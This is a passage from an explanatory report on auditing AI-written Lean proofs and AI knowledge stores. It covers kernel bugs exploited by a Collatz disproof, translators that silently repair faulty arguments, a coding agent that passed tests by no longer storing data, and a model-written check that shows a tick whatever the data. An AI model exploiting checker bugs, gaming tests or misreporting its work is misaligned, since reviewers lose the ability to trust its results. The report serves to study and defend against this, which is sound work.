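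In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes a bug in how the kernel checked nested types, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. To handle these types, the kernel generates a simpler helper type. Any part of the original definition that had no effect on the data disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked it. An author could put an expression of the wrong type in that part and derive a contradiction. Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel, but a program can send definitions to the kernel directly.

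Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but it failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression. The disproof put an expression that exploited this bug in the place that Lean's kernel skipped, so it passed both checkers. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

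On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released a new version the same day. Lean (2026) advised people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda too.

AI also helped people find other bugs in the kernel. Six days earlier, Lean (2026) had released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, although only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several more with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and Lean's developers fixed them all. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. So the evidence shows that AI systems can find such bugs, but not that they use them to avoid writing a proof.

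### What de Moura and Paulson concluded

De Moura considers the case a reason to keep using independent kernels, because the false proof had to exploit different bugs in two programs. De Moura also defends storing proof terms, because a kernel can check a stored term in a separate process, where the code that produced it can't interfere. Some people suggested restricting which programs can send definitions to the kernel. De Moura replies that an attacker could still write proof files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions.

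Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that proof objects use a lot of memory for little benefit. Paulson works on Isabelle, a rival proof assistant. In a design that Robin Milner developed decades ago, "theorem" is a protected data type and only the kernel's rules of inference can create theorems, so the program doesn't have to store the proof. Paulson compares proof objects to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case yours breaks down. In July, the backup that proof objects are meant to provide also failed.

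Paulson also thinks systems such as Lean put too much into the kernel. In set theory and simple type theory, developers can construct recursive functions and complicated data types from a few basic principles. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction can't introduce a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step. Lean's kernel handles nested types itself, and the Collatz bug was in that code. Paulson recommends HOL Light and HOL4, two proof assistants with smaller kernels, but acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

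Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs found with OpenAI's help. Those were bugs that people went looking for, not false theorems that anyone had published, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses. How much it helps depends on how different the two kernels are. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official one because its developers had copied the relevant design. An auditor also can't just multiply the chances of a bug in each kernel, because an attacker can combine known bugs, as happened in the Collatz disproof.

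Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel still holds, and it doesn't require giving up proof terms. Lean's developers have moved toward a smaller kernel. Breitner built a tool that constructs Lean's complicated data types from five basic ones and proves that they follow the expected rules. Others are simplifying the logic and writing simpler kernels.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean would come with four additional kernels. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all on a proof.

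| Kernel | Written in | What its developers have proved about it |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Nothing comparable |
| nanoda | Rust | Nothing comparable |
| lean4lean | Lean | Part of a proof that it correctly implements Lean's logic |
| con-leche | Lean | Everything it accepts is consistent, if set theory is |
| con-ron | Rust | It follows con-leche's checking algorithm |

Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof translates Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each expression of that type becomes a member of the set. A contradiction has no proofs, so its type becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a contradiction, that proof would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

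Breitner first tried to build a kernel that would justify each step in set theory as it ran, but the extra work made it too slow. Con-leche's proof covers every possible input in advance, so the kernel can be fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, using about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In November, mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

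A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche give a wrong verdict. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved, with a tool called Aeneas, that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug.

### Why something is still assumed

Con-leche's proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. It needs some such assumption because, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, no consistent system of axioms with clear rules and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A proof that Lean's logic is consistent must therefore assume something that Lean can't prove, unless Lean is inconsistent.

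Logicians know fairly precisely how much Lean assumes. Its type theory is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the claim that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinity. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that Lean and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Such statements include the Collatz conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician who already accepts the extended set theory takes on no additional logical risk by accepting Lean's proofs of them.

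Con-leche's verification is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof. A bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof happened to trigger it. Two verified kernels could also both return the wrong result if the processor or memory were faulty.

### Testing a proof that a machine wrote

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, whatever the model's motives. This is a precaution, because building a Lean project can run arbitrary code and nobody has read that code.

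A third party can test such a proof in five steps:

1. Write the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file, with "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. Build the submitted project in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage the rest of the computer.
3. Make sure that the build includes the file with the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists this separately, because a project can compile without errors while leaving that file out.
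4. List the axioms and reject anything beyond the standard three, unless there is a good reason for it.
5. Export the proof term and check it outside the sandbox with current versions of several kernels.

A tool called comparator does most of this. It also checks that the submitted statement and every definition it uses match the trusted file, so an author can't quietly change the meaning of a symbol. The table compares its protection with that of simpler checks.

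| Check | Problems it can catch | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | An unfinished proof of this theorem | "Sorry" or an added axiom in another theorem it uses |
| `#print axioms` | Gaps and added axioms anywhere behind the theorem | Theorems added without the kernel's approval |
| lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Deliberately corrupted proof files, kernel bugs |
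| comparator with several kernels | Altered statements, malicious code, bugs in only some kernels | A bug in every kernel, an escape from the sandbox, a mistake in the trusted file |

Comparator would have accepted the Collatz disproof in July if the auditor had used only the official kernel, or the official kernel and the old version of nanoda. The test therefore depends on keeping the kernels up to date. Proofs that use native evaluation must be handled separately, because external kernels can't run Lean's compiler to check the result.

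### Checking 13 million lines

These tests are quick for a short proof, but AI systems now write very long ones. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. In August 2026, Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives its length as 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

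Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the company checked the proof. Many agents worked in parallel on a platform that compiled each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. This saved time, but proofs can pass such checks and still be circular, as when theorem A relies on B and B relies on A. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, a Claude agent told the team to treat this as provisional until an independent recheck was finished.

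The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had relied on anything beyond the three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed the statement and replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. A version of nanoda, modified to run faster but with the same typing rules, also accepted the proof.

Few outsiders could repeat this check, because a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes trying it in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard's own computer quickly ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to make any claims about the proof until it compiled. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a 96-core machine, where the proof compiled. This is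 useful confirmation, although a check on the author's machine is less independent than one on the auditor's own.

Long proofs are also hard to maintain. When the team moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs. Fixes to the official kernel come with new versions of Lean, so an auditor who wants to rebuild a large proof with the latest fixes may first have to wait for someone to repair it.

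De Moura mentions an even larger project, with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external kernels can't handle projects of this size. Lean's developers are working on a more compact format for exported proofs and on incremental checking, which would let an auditor recheck only the parts of a proof that have changed.

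## Whether a formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker's kernel compares a proof with a formal statement. It can't compare the statement with what the author had in mind. Anyone can see that "17 * 24 = 408" says what it should, but Fermat's Last Theorem takes more care. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena discusses a short Lean version that amounts to this:

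```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : n ≥ 3) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by sorry
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well formed. Unless Lean's kernel has a bug, nobody could replace the "sorry" with a proof, so trying to prove the theorem would expose this mistake.

Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are harder to notice. Rute (2025) gives the example of someone who needs the fact that ½ is less than 1 and writes it in Lean as "1/2 < 1". By default, Lean treats these as natural numbers and rounds the division down to 0. The proof is valid, but it shows only that 0 is less than 1, which is not the fact the person needed.

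### OpenAI's October 2026 release

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results by an unreleased model. According to Xena, about 290 of them came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Some of the code proves only intermediate results, perhaps because OpenAI published before the formalisations were complete. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, a substantial result but not the conjecture.

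For the other 250 or so, someone has to compare the formal statement with the paper. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Kevin Buzzard wrote on Xena that nobody had tested this systematically, but he saw no reason to expect failures. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that the papers are at different stages of verification.

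A result can also be labelled "proved" when only a narrower claim has been proved. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) audited ten projects from a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying integers. Five were marked "Proved". Three of those established the full claim, and the other two covered only particular constants.

### Definitions that run to thousands of lines

Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The original proof of this classification takes up roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents wrote a 43.1-million-line Lean proof in 24 days.

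The final statement is a few lines long, but it depends on definitions of all the families and sporadic groups. Xena estimates that about 5,600 of the more than 250,000 lines the file imports contain the definitions that matter. These definitions belong to Tau Ceti, a library in which people review the plans and AI systems write all the code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. When Carneiro and Commelin (2024) discussed how to state the classification in Lean, Commelin wanted people to write the statement by hand even if AI did the proofs.

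To understand the theorem, a human reviewer needs to read only its statement and the definitions it uses, not the other 43 million lines. Mickus and Petkevičius explain that once the kernel has accepted the complete proof, a strange helper lemma inside it can't make the final theorem false.

### A correct Lean proof from a wrong argument

Even if the formal statement says what was meant, three claims are easy to confuse: that the theorem is true, that the formal proof is valid, and that the written proof is valid. A valid formal proof establishes that the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong.

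The classification contains a real example, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument for the theorem and uses a different route. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says the theorem is true although its proof was wrong. The problem was the most substantial of 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve.

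In this case the formalisers noticed the flaw and reported it. An AI translator may repair a flaw without mentioning it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The second claim is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

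The researchers asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to how such systems work. The AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the theorem, but the kernel does not compare the code with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by proving the theorem a different way.

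### Four derivatives or five

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's theorem is that a solution to them can "blow up" in finite time, and the proof comes in two versions, a paper for people to read and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the code differ in some intermediate steps.

One difference concerns Lemma 8.6, which deals with an operation N⁻¹ that undoes a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the result can be when the operation is applied to a smooth function F. Let size(G, r) be the largest absolute value reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r. Then for every m, the two versions are:

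Paper: size(N⁻¹F, m) ≤ C × size(F, m + 4)
Lean: size(N⁻¹F, m) ≤ K × size(F, m + 5)

C and K can depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F.

The extra derivative comes from how each proof bounds an infinite sum. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has r derivatives of limited size, the wave for k has a height of at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)^r. Taking m derivatives can multiply this by about |k|^m, and N⁻¹ can multiply it by about 1 + |k|. The paper uses r = m + 4, so its terms shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)³. The Lean code uses r = m + 5, which raises the power to 4. Both work because, in two dimensions, the sum is finite for any power above 2.

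The second difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one quantity, while the Lean bound depends on two, and the Lean code derives its bound by a different method.

The kernel accepted the whole Lean proof, so the blow-up theorem is still proved, and the bounds in the code are strong enough to prove it. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They argue that the Lean code doesn't certify the paper's version of Lemma 8.6, so a mathematician who wants to use that lemma elsewhere has to check the written argument. OpenAI described the code as formalising the paper's "results", which needn't include every step used to prove them.

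The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a broader objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority, and thinks mathematicians should still study the results until they have convinced themselves.

### Translators that correct mistakes

Autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, could help an auditor check a model's reasoning one step at a time, but the translation has to preserve any mistakes. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a translator called Kimina failed to do this with the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45). Kimina declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible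 assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that people had marked as correct and had a language model alter each one to make it false. They translated both versions and ran an automatic prover on the translations. If the prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had silently corrected it. All four specialised translators did this often, and the one that translated correct steps best generally did it most. Four general-purpose models did it less. The specialised models' training probably rewards provable statements, which aren't always accurate translations.

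Default values cause another kind of error. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib supplies a value where the result would be undefined in a textbook. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) discusses the statement that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook statement is meant for invertible matrices. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the formal statement is false: the set containing only the zero matrix is closed under products and inverses but does not contain the identity.

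Zhang and colleagues tested translators on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as accepted if it compiled and AI judges gave it at least 9 out of 10 for accuracy.

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent with Lean and search tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

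People reviewed every translation by the agent that compiled but that the judges rejected. They confirmed errors in 54 of the 227 statements, or 23.8%. Feedback from Lean was the main reason the agent's code compiled so often, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled because of it failed the accuracy test.

The newer models probably do better than 83.3%. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of their translations, but a further review by two AI models attributed only 4 of those rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the newer models' overall error rate is unknown. These models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

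### What the hardness theorem covers

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Their example starts with a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For polynomial number e, let n_e be the smallest natural number n for which

p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x_k. The text then defines r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and states that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r_e has a meaning only if n_e exists.

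For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so n_e doesn't exist. A careless translation still compiles, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes r_e equal to 1.

According to the theorem, when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every e whether n_e exists, even if the algorithm can find out whether any given program finishes. Bastounis and colleagues then construct harder versions of the question, with no upper limit on their difficulty, and conclude informally that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

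That conclusion assumes that the translator handles every text of this kind, always either translates the text or declares that no translation exists, and settles whether n_e exists before translating. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may answer "unclear". The third assumption is also questionable, because a translator could write "if n_e exists, then…" and leave its existence as open as the author did.

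Like Rice's theorem, the result doesn't determine how hard a particular text is. For example, one line of algebra settles the case of x₁ + x₂ − n. The result also doesn't explain the differences in the Navier–Stokes code, which arose because the code had to prove the theorem but didn't have to follow the paper.

### Software that meets its specification

Programmers face the same problem when they decide what a program has to do. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed its tests, even though it was useless. A formal proof would not have ruled this out if the specification had left out storage.

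Lorica's more successful example is lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. AI agents made the program faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. Even this specification doesn't capture the program's whole purpose, since a program that left every file at its full size would also satisfy it. The developers therefore also need benchmarks.

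Often the proof is about a simplified model of the program, and that model can be wrong too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original paper on Raft, the method Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions by leading AI models scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real program. A partial remedy is to run the formal model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results.

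### How well the remedies work

Human review is the most direct remedy, but reviewers don't always agree. Zhang and colleagues studied a random sample of 59 translations, and each pair of the three reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of them. The reviewers scored the matrix statement 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

AI judges are cheaper and can be useful for a first pass. In the same sample, most of the reviewers agreed with 44 of the 46 translations that the judges accepted. But results vary with the judge. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but recognised only 52.4% of the results that the code actually formalised.

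Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, a claim that relied mainly on AI judges. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta's paper said that 56% of the book's target statements had been formalised, but the user could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

Another remedy is to translate the formal statement back into prose, so that people who don't read Lean can compare it with the original. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean and back. Experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Only four of these 40 cases involved an error in the translation back into prose, so in this setting the prose usually reflected the Lean code accurately. But prose can hide a default value, since a reader who sees "the inverse of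 A" may not realize that it is set to 0 when A has no inverse. Bastounis and colleagues add that someone still has to check the prose against both the code and the original.

An auditor can also test a definition by proving facts that should follow from it. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves how many elements each has and that each is simple. A wrong definition would be unlikely to pass both tests, but they aren't always enough. Two of the infinite families contain different groups of the same size, so Höhn needs a further property to distinguish them. If someone proved that Höhn's groups were the same as those in Tau Ceti, each set of definitions would support the other.

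Buzzard considers a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement of the classification itself is right. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and nobody could have proved it. A definition that let in too many groups would make the claim easier to prove, so the proof wouldn't expose the error. To rule that out, an auditor would need a separate proof that every group on the list is simple.

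## What can be verified in a store of knowledge

A conclusion can follow from a correctly worded formal statement and still depend on a fact that no proof establishes. Many AI systems keep such facts in a store of knowledge, such as a database, a collection of documents or an agent's long-term memory. An auditor checking an answer therefore has to check the store as well as the reasoning.

In an invented case, an engineer inspects Mill Bridge in March and writes in a report, "The bridge carries 40 tonnes." A language model reads the report and enters the limit in the store. One of the system's rules requires it to refuse any lorry heavier than the recorded limit. On 14 May, a driver asks to cross with a 38-tonne lorry, and the system allows it.

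| Part of the system | In the bridge case | What an auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The engineer's report | The file is the one the engineer signed |
| Extraction | A model turns a sentence into "limit = 40 tonnes" | The sentence is in the report |
| Stored entry | Mill Bridge, limit 40 tonnes | Nobody has altered the entry |
| Inference rule | Refuse any lorry above the limit | The system used the approved version |
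| Answer | The 38-tonne lorry may cross | The answer follows from the entry and the rule |
| Log of changes | A dated list of entries and decisions | The log yields the store's contents on any past date |

### Detecting a changed entry

A hash chain lets an auditor detect changes to old entries. Each entry gets a hash, a short fingerprint of the kind that providers use to commit to a model's weights. The hash is computed from both the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry also changes the hashes after it.

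A toy version is easy to work out by hand. Give each entry a code number: 40 for the limit, 12 for the rule (rule number 12) and 38 for the lorry. Starting from a previous hash of 0,

new hash = the remainder when 10 × previous hash + 7 × code is divided by 97.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Bridge carries 40 tonnes | 10 × 0 + 7 × 40 = 280 | 86 |
| Rule 12: refuse heavier lorries | 10 × 86 + 7 × 12 = 944 | 71 |
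| A 38-tonne lorry may cross | 10 × 71 + 7 × 38 = 976 | 6 |

If someone later changes the limit from 40 to 44, the hashes become 17, 60 and 90. An auditor who wrote down the original final hash, 6, in May can then tell that something has changed.

The toy formula has only 97 possible results, so a forger could easily find a false entry with the same result as the original. A limit of 137 tonnes, for example, also gives 86. Real systems apply a function such as SHA-256 to the full text of each entry. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result.

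The auditor also needs a copy of the latest hash that the operator can't alter. Otherwise, someone who controls the whole log could change 40 to 44 and recalculate the hashes, or delete the lorry's entry and leave a valid chain that ends in 71. And if the model had misread the report and entered 44, the chain would show only that the 44 hadn't been changed since.

### Tracing an entry to its source

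To check the extraction, the auditor needs the entry's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. For the limit, the provenance could include a hash of the report, the page and sentence, the date of the inspection and the model that extracted the figure. A program can then search the report for that sentence.

Finding the quoted words in the source doesn't show that they support the entry, so someone has to read the context. If the engineer had written "The bridge carries 40 tonnes once the new bearings are in", then "The bridge carries 40 tonnes" would still be an exact quotation.

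Language models often cite sources that don't support what they write. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from four services, and that about a quarter of citations didn't support their sentence. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and that nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers to questions about the news.

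Developers have since released newer models, so current rates may be lower. Some of the figures are also shares of sentences or statements, while others are shares of whole answers, and a long answer has more chances to include an unsupported statement.

A provenance record that names the extracting model doesn't show how the developer made that model. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that people who receive only a model's weights can't check whether the weights came from the training procedure the developer describes. To check this, they would need a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same declared inputs gets a bit-for-bit identical result.

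### Rebuilding an earlier state

The rule is simple to check. A program looks up the limit, compares 38 with 40 and confirms that the lorry was light enough. But it has to use the limit the store held at the time.

Suppose another engineer inspects the bridge on 10 May and lowers the limit to 30 tonnes, but nobody enters the new report until 2 June. An auditor who looks at the store in July will see a limit of 30 tonnes and may conclude that the system misapplied its rule. If the system adds new entries without overwriting old ones, the auditor can start with an empty store and apply the logged changes up to 14 May. This gives a limit of 40 tonnes, so the system applied its rule correctly.

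The log should therefore record both the date of each inspection and the date of each entry. The entry dates show what information the system could have had on 14 May. The inspection dates show that an engineer had already found the bridge weaker by then, and that the organisation took more than three weeks to enter the finding.

Rebuilding the store is easier than replaying a language model. The auditor can use the model's recorded output, "limit = 40 tonnes", instead of running the extraction again, and every later step has only one correct result.

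### What the store can't show

All these checks could pass even if the bridge was unsafe in March. The engineer's gauge may have been faulty. A calibration certificate for the gauge would make that less likely, but the certificate is another document that depends on another measurement.

The bridge may also have changed since the inspection. If a flood damaged a pier in April, the entry would still be an accurate record of what the engineer found in March. The system could reject inspections more than 90 days old, but that rule only checks the report's age, so it can't detect the damage.

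Missing reports are harder to detect than altered ones. A search can establish that the store contains no contrary report, but not that nobody wrote one. It helps if the inspectors number every report, because a store that holds reports 1, 2 and 4 must lack report 3. Even then, an auditor can't tell from the store alone whether any reports after the last one are missing.

The word "carries" may also mean something different to the engineer and to whoever wrote the rule. Like a formal statement, a database field can be precise and still misrepresent what its source meant. Two 38-tonne lorries crossing together would each pass the rule, but they would put 76 tonnes on the bridge, which would exceed the limit if the engineer meant the total load. Someone has to ask the engineer or find the standard the engineer followed.

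Bowers and Ludäscher ran into similar limits when they used a model to analyse a US Supreme Court case. The model extracted 40 arguments from 164 pages of legal briefs, along with 92 links, each marking one argument as attacking or supporting another. A program written by the model confirmed that every link joined two listed arguments. The model's output included a caveat that experts would still have to check the legal accuracy. The program also could not detect that Bowers and Ludäscher had used only some of the briefs in the case.

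The program also reported that the arguments were consistent with the order in which the lawyers filed the briefs. But the printed code never compares the filing order of two briefs, and it displays a tick regardless of the data. An auditor should therefore read the code of a check, or at least give it faulty data to see whether it can fail.

### NormCode: isolating each step

Some designs separate the steps that a program can check from those that depend on a model's judgement. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for writing AI workflows in which each step receives only the inputs that the plan lists for it. Some steps call a language model. The others, such as selecting, grouping or looping over data, always give the same output for the same input. Every step has a number, and the system logs its inputs and outputs.

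In the bridge case, step 1.1 might use a model to extract the limit, step 1.2 might select an entry from the store, and step 1.3 might compare the two weights. If the answer was wrong, the auditor could see exactly what input each step received.

Isolation can also hide information. If step 1.1 dropped a footnote about frost, later steps that receive only its excerpt couldn't detect the omission, because they can't look back at the document. Guan and colleagues present this restriction as an advantage. A mechanical step can also do the wrong thing reliably. One of NormCode's operators picks the first valid result from a list, so if the list starts with the oldest report, the system will use an outdated limit every time.

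The evidence for NormCode consists of two demonstrations. The system ran its own compiler, which turns a plain-language instruction into an executable plan, as a workflow of about 50 steps. It also added numbers of up to 150 digits with 100% accuracy. The addition ran as Python code, so the result shows that the system can coordinate a calculation but doesn't show that its model calls are reliable. Guan and colleagues had not yet compared NormCode with other frameworks. They state that compilation "validates structure, not intent", so a structurally valid plan may not achieve its purpose.

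### TRACE: no lasting change without a record

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record for claims that an AI system would act on. The system may not save a memory or approve a plan until a record exists. The record lists the claim, its type, the evidence, the objections, anything missing and a verdict: accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject. Corrections become new versions, so the old ones remain available.

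The type matters because different types of claim need different evidence. One example in the paper is the argument that pupils who take music lessons do better in maths, so schools should fund music to raise maths scores. The record splits this into an association that data could confirm, a causal claim that the association doesn't establish, and a recommendation that depends on the causal claim. "The bridge carried 40 tonnes in March" and "the bridge will carry this lorry today" would also get separate records.

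Chang and Chang also describe an invented flood rescue. A model predicts a 0.92 chance that a boat will get through a northern channel, but flags the situation as unlike those it can predict well. The record therefore lists the decision as deferred and includes a request for a drone to inspect the channel. The drone finds debris, a new version of the record lists the route as rejected, and the boat takes a southern detour after a separate check.

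Some of TRACE's checks are formal, such as whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. Others test whether a verdict stays the same when someone rewords the argument, and changes when someone removes decisive evidence. Some labels are harder to verify because people agree on them only moderately, and people often dispute the overall quality scores. Even the formal checks start from premises that a model or person wrote. In the bridge case, comparing 38 with 40 is mechanical, but a model supplied the figure of 40.

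Chang and Chang acknowledge that a system could invent evidence and still fill in every field correctly: "Gates verify field consistency, not field truth." They chose the numbers in the flood example to illustrate the design and leave testing it in a working system to future work. They name results that would count against the design, such as finding that an agent that uses the records makes as many errors as one that doesn't.

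### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include safety components used in managing road traffic, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

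The Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The bridge system also uses a language model to read reports, so this exception probably wouldn't apply.

For most high-risk systems, the Act leaves the contents of the log fairly open. It doesn't prescribe a hash chain or require enough detail to rebuild every past state. But logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Guan and colleagues write that NormCode's records satisfy requirements like the Act's, but the Act also requires risk management, data governance and human oversight.

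The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date when duties for most high-risk systems would begin. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. An operator can find the date that applies in the current consolidated text.

### Proofs relative to a world model

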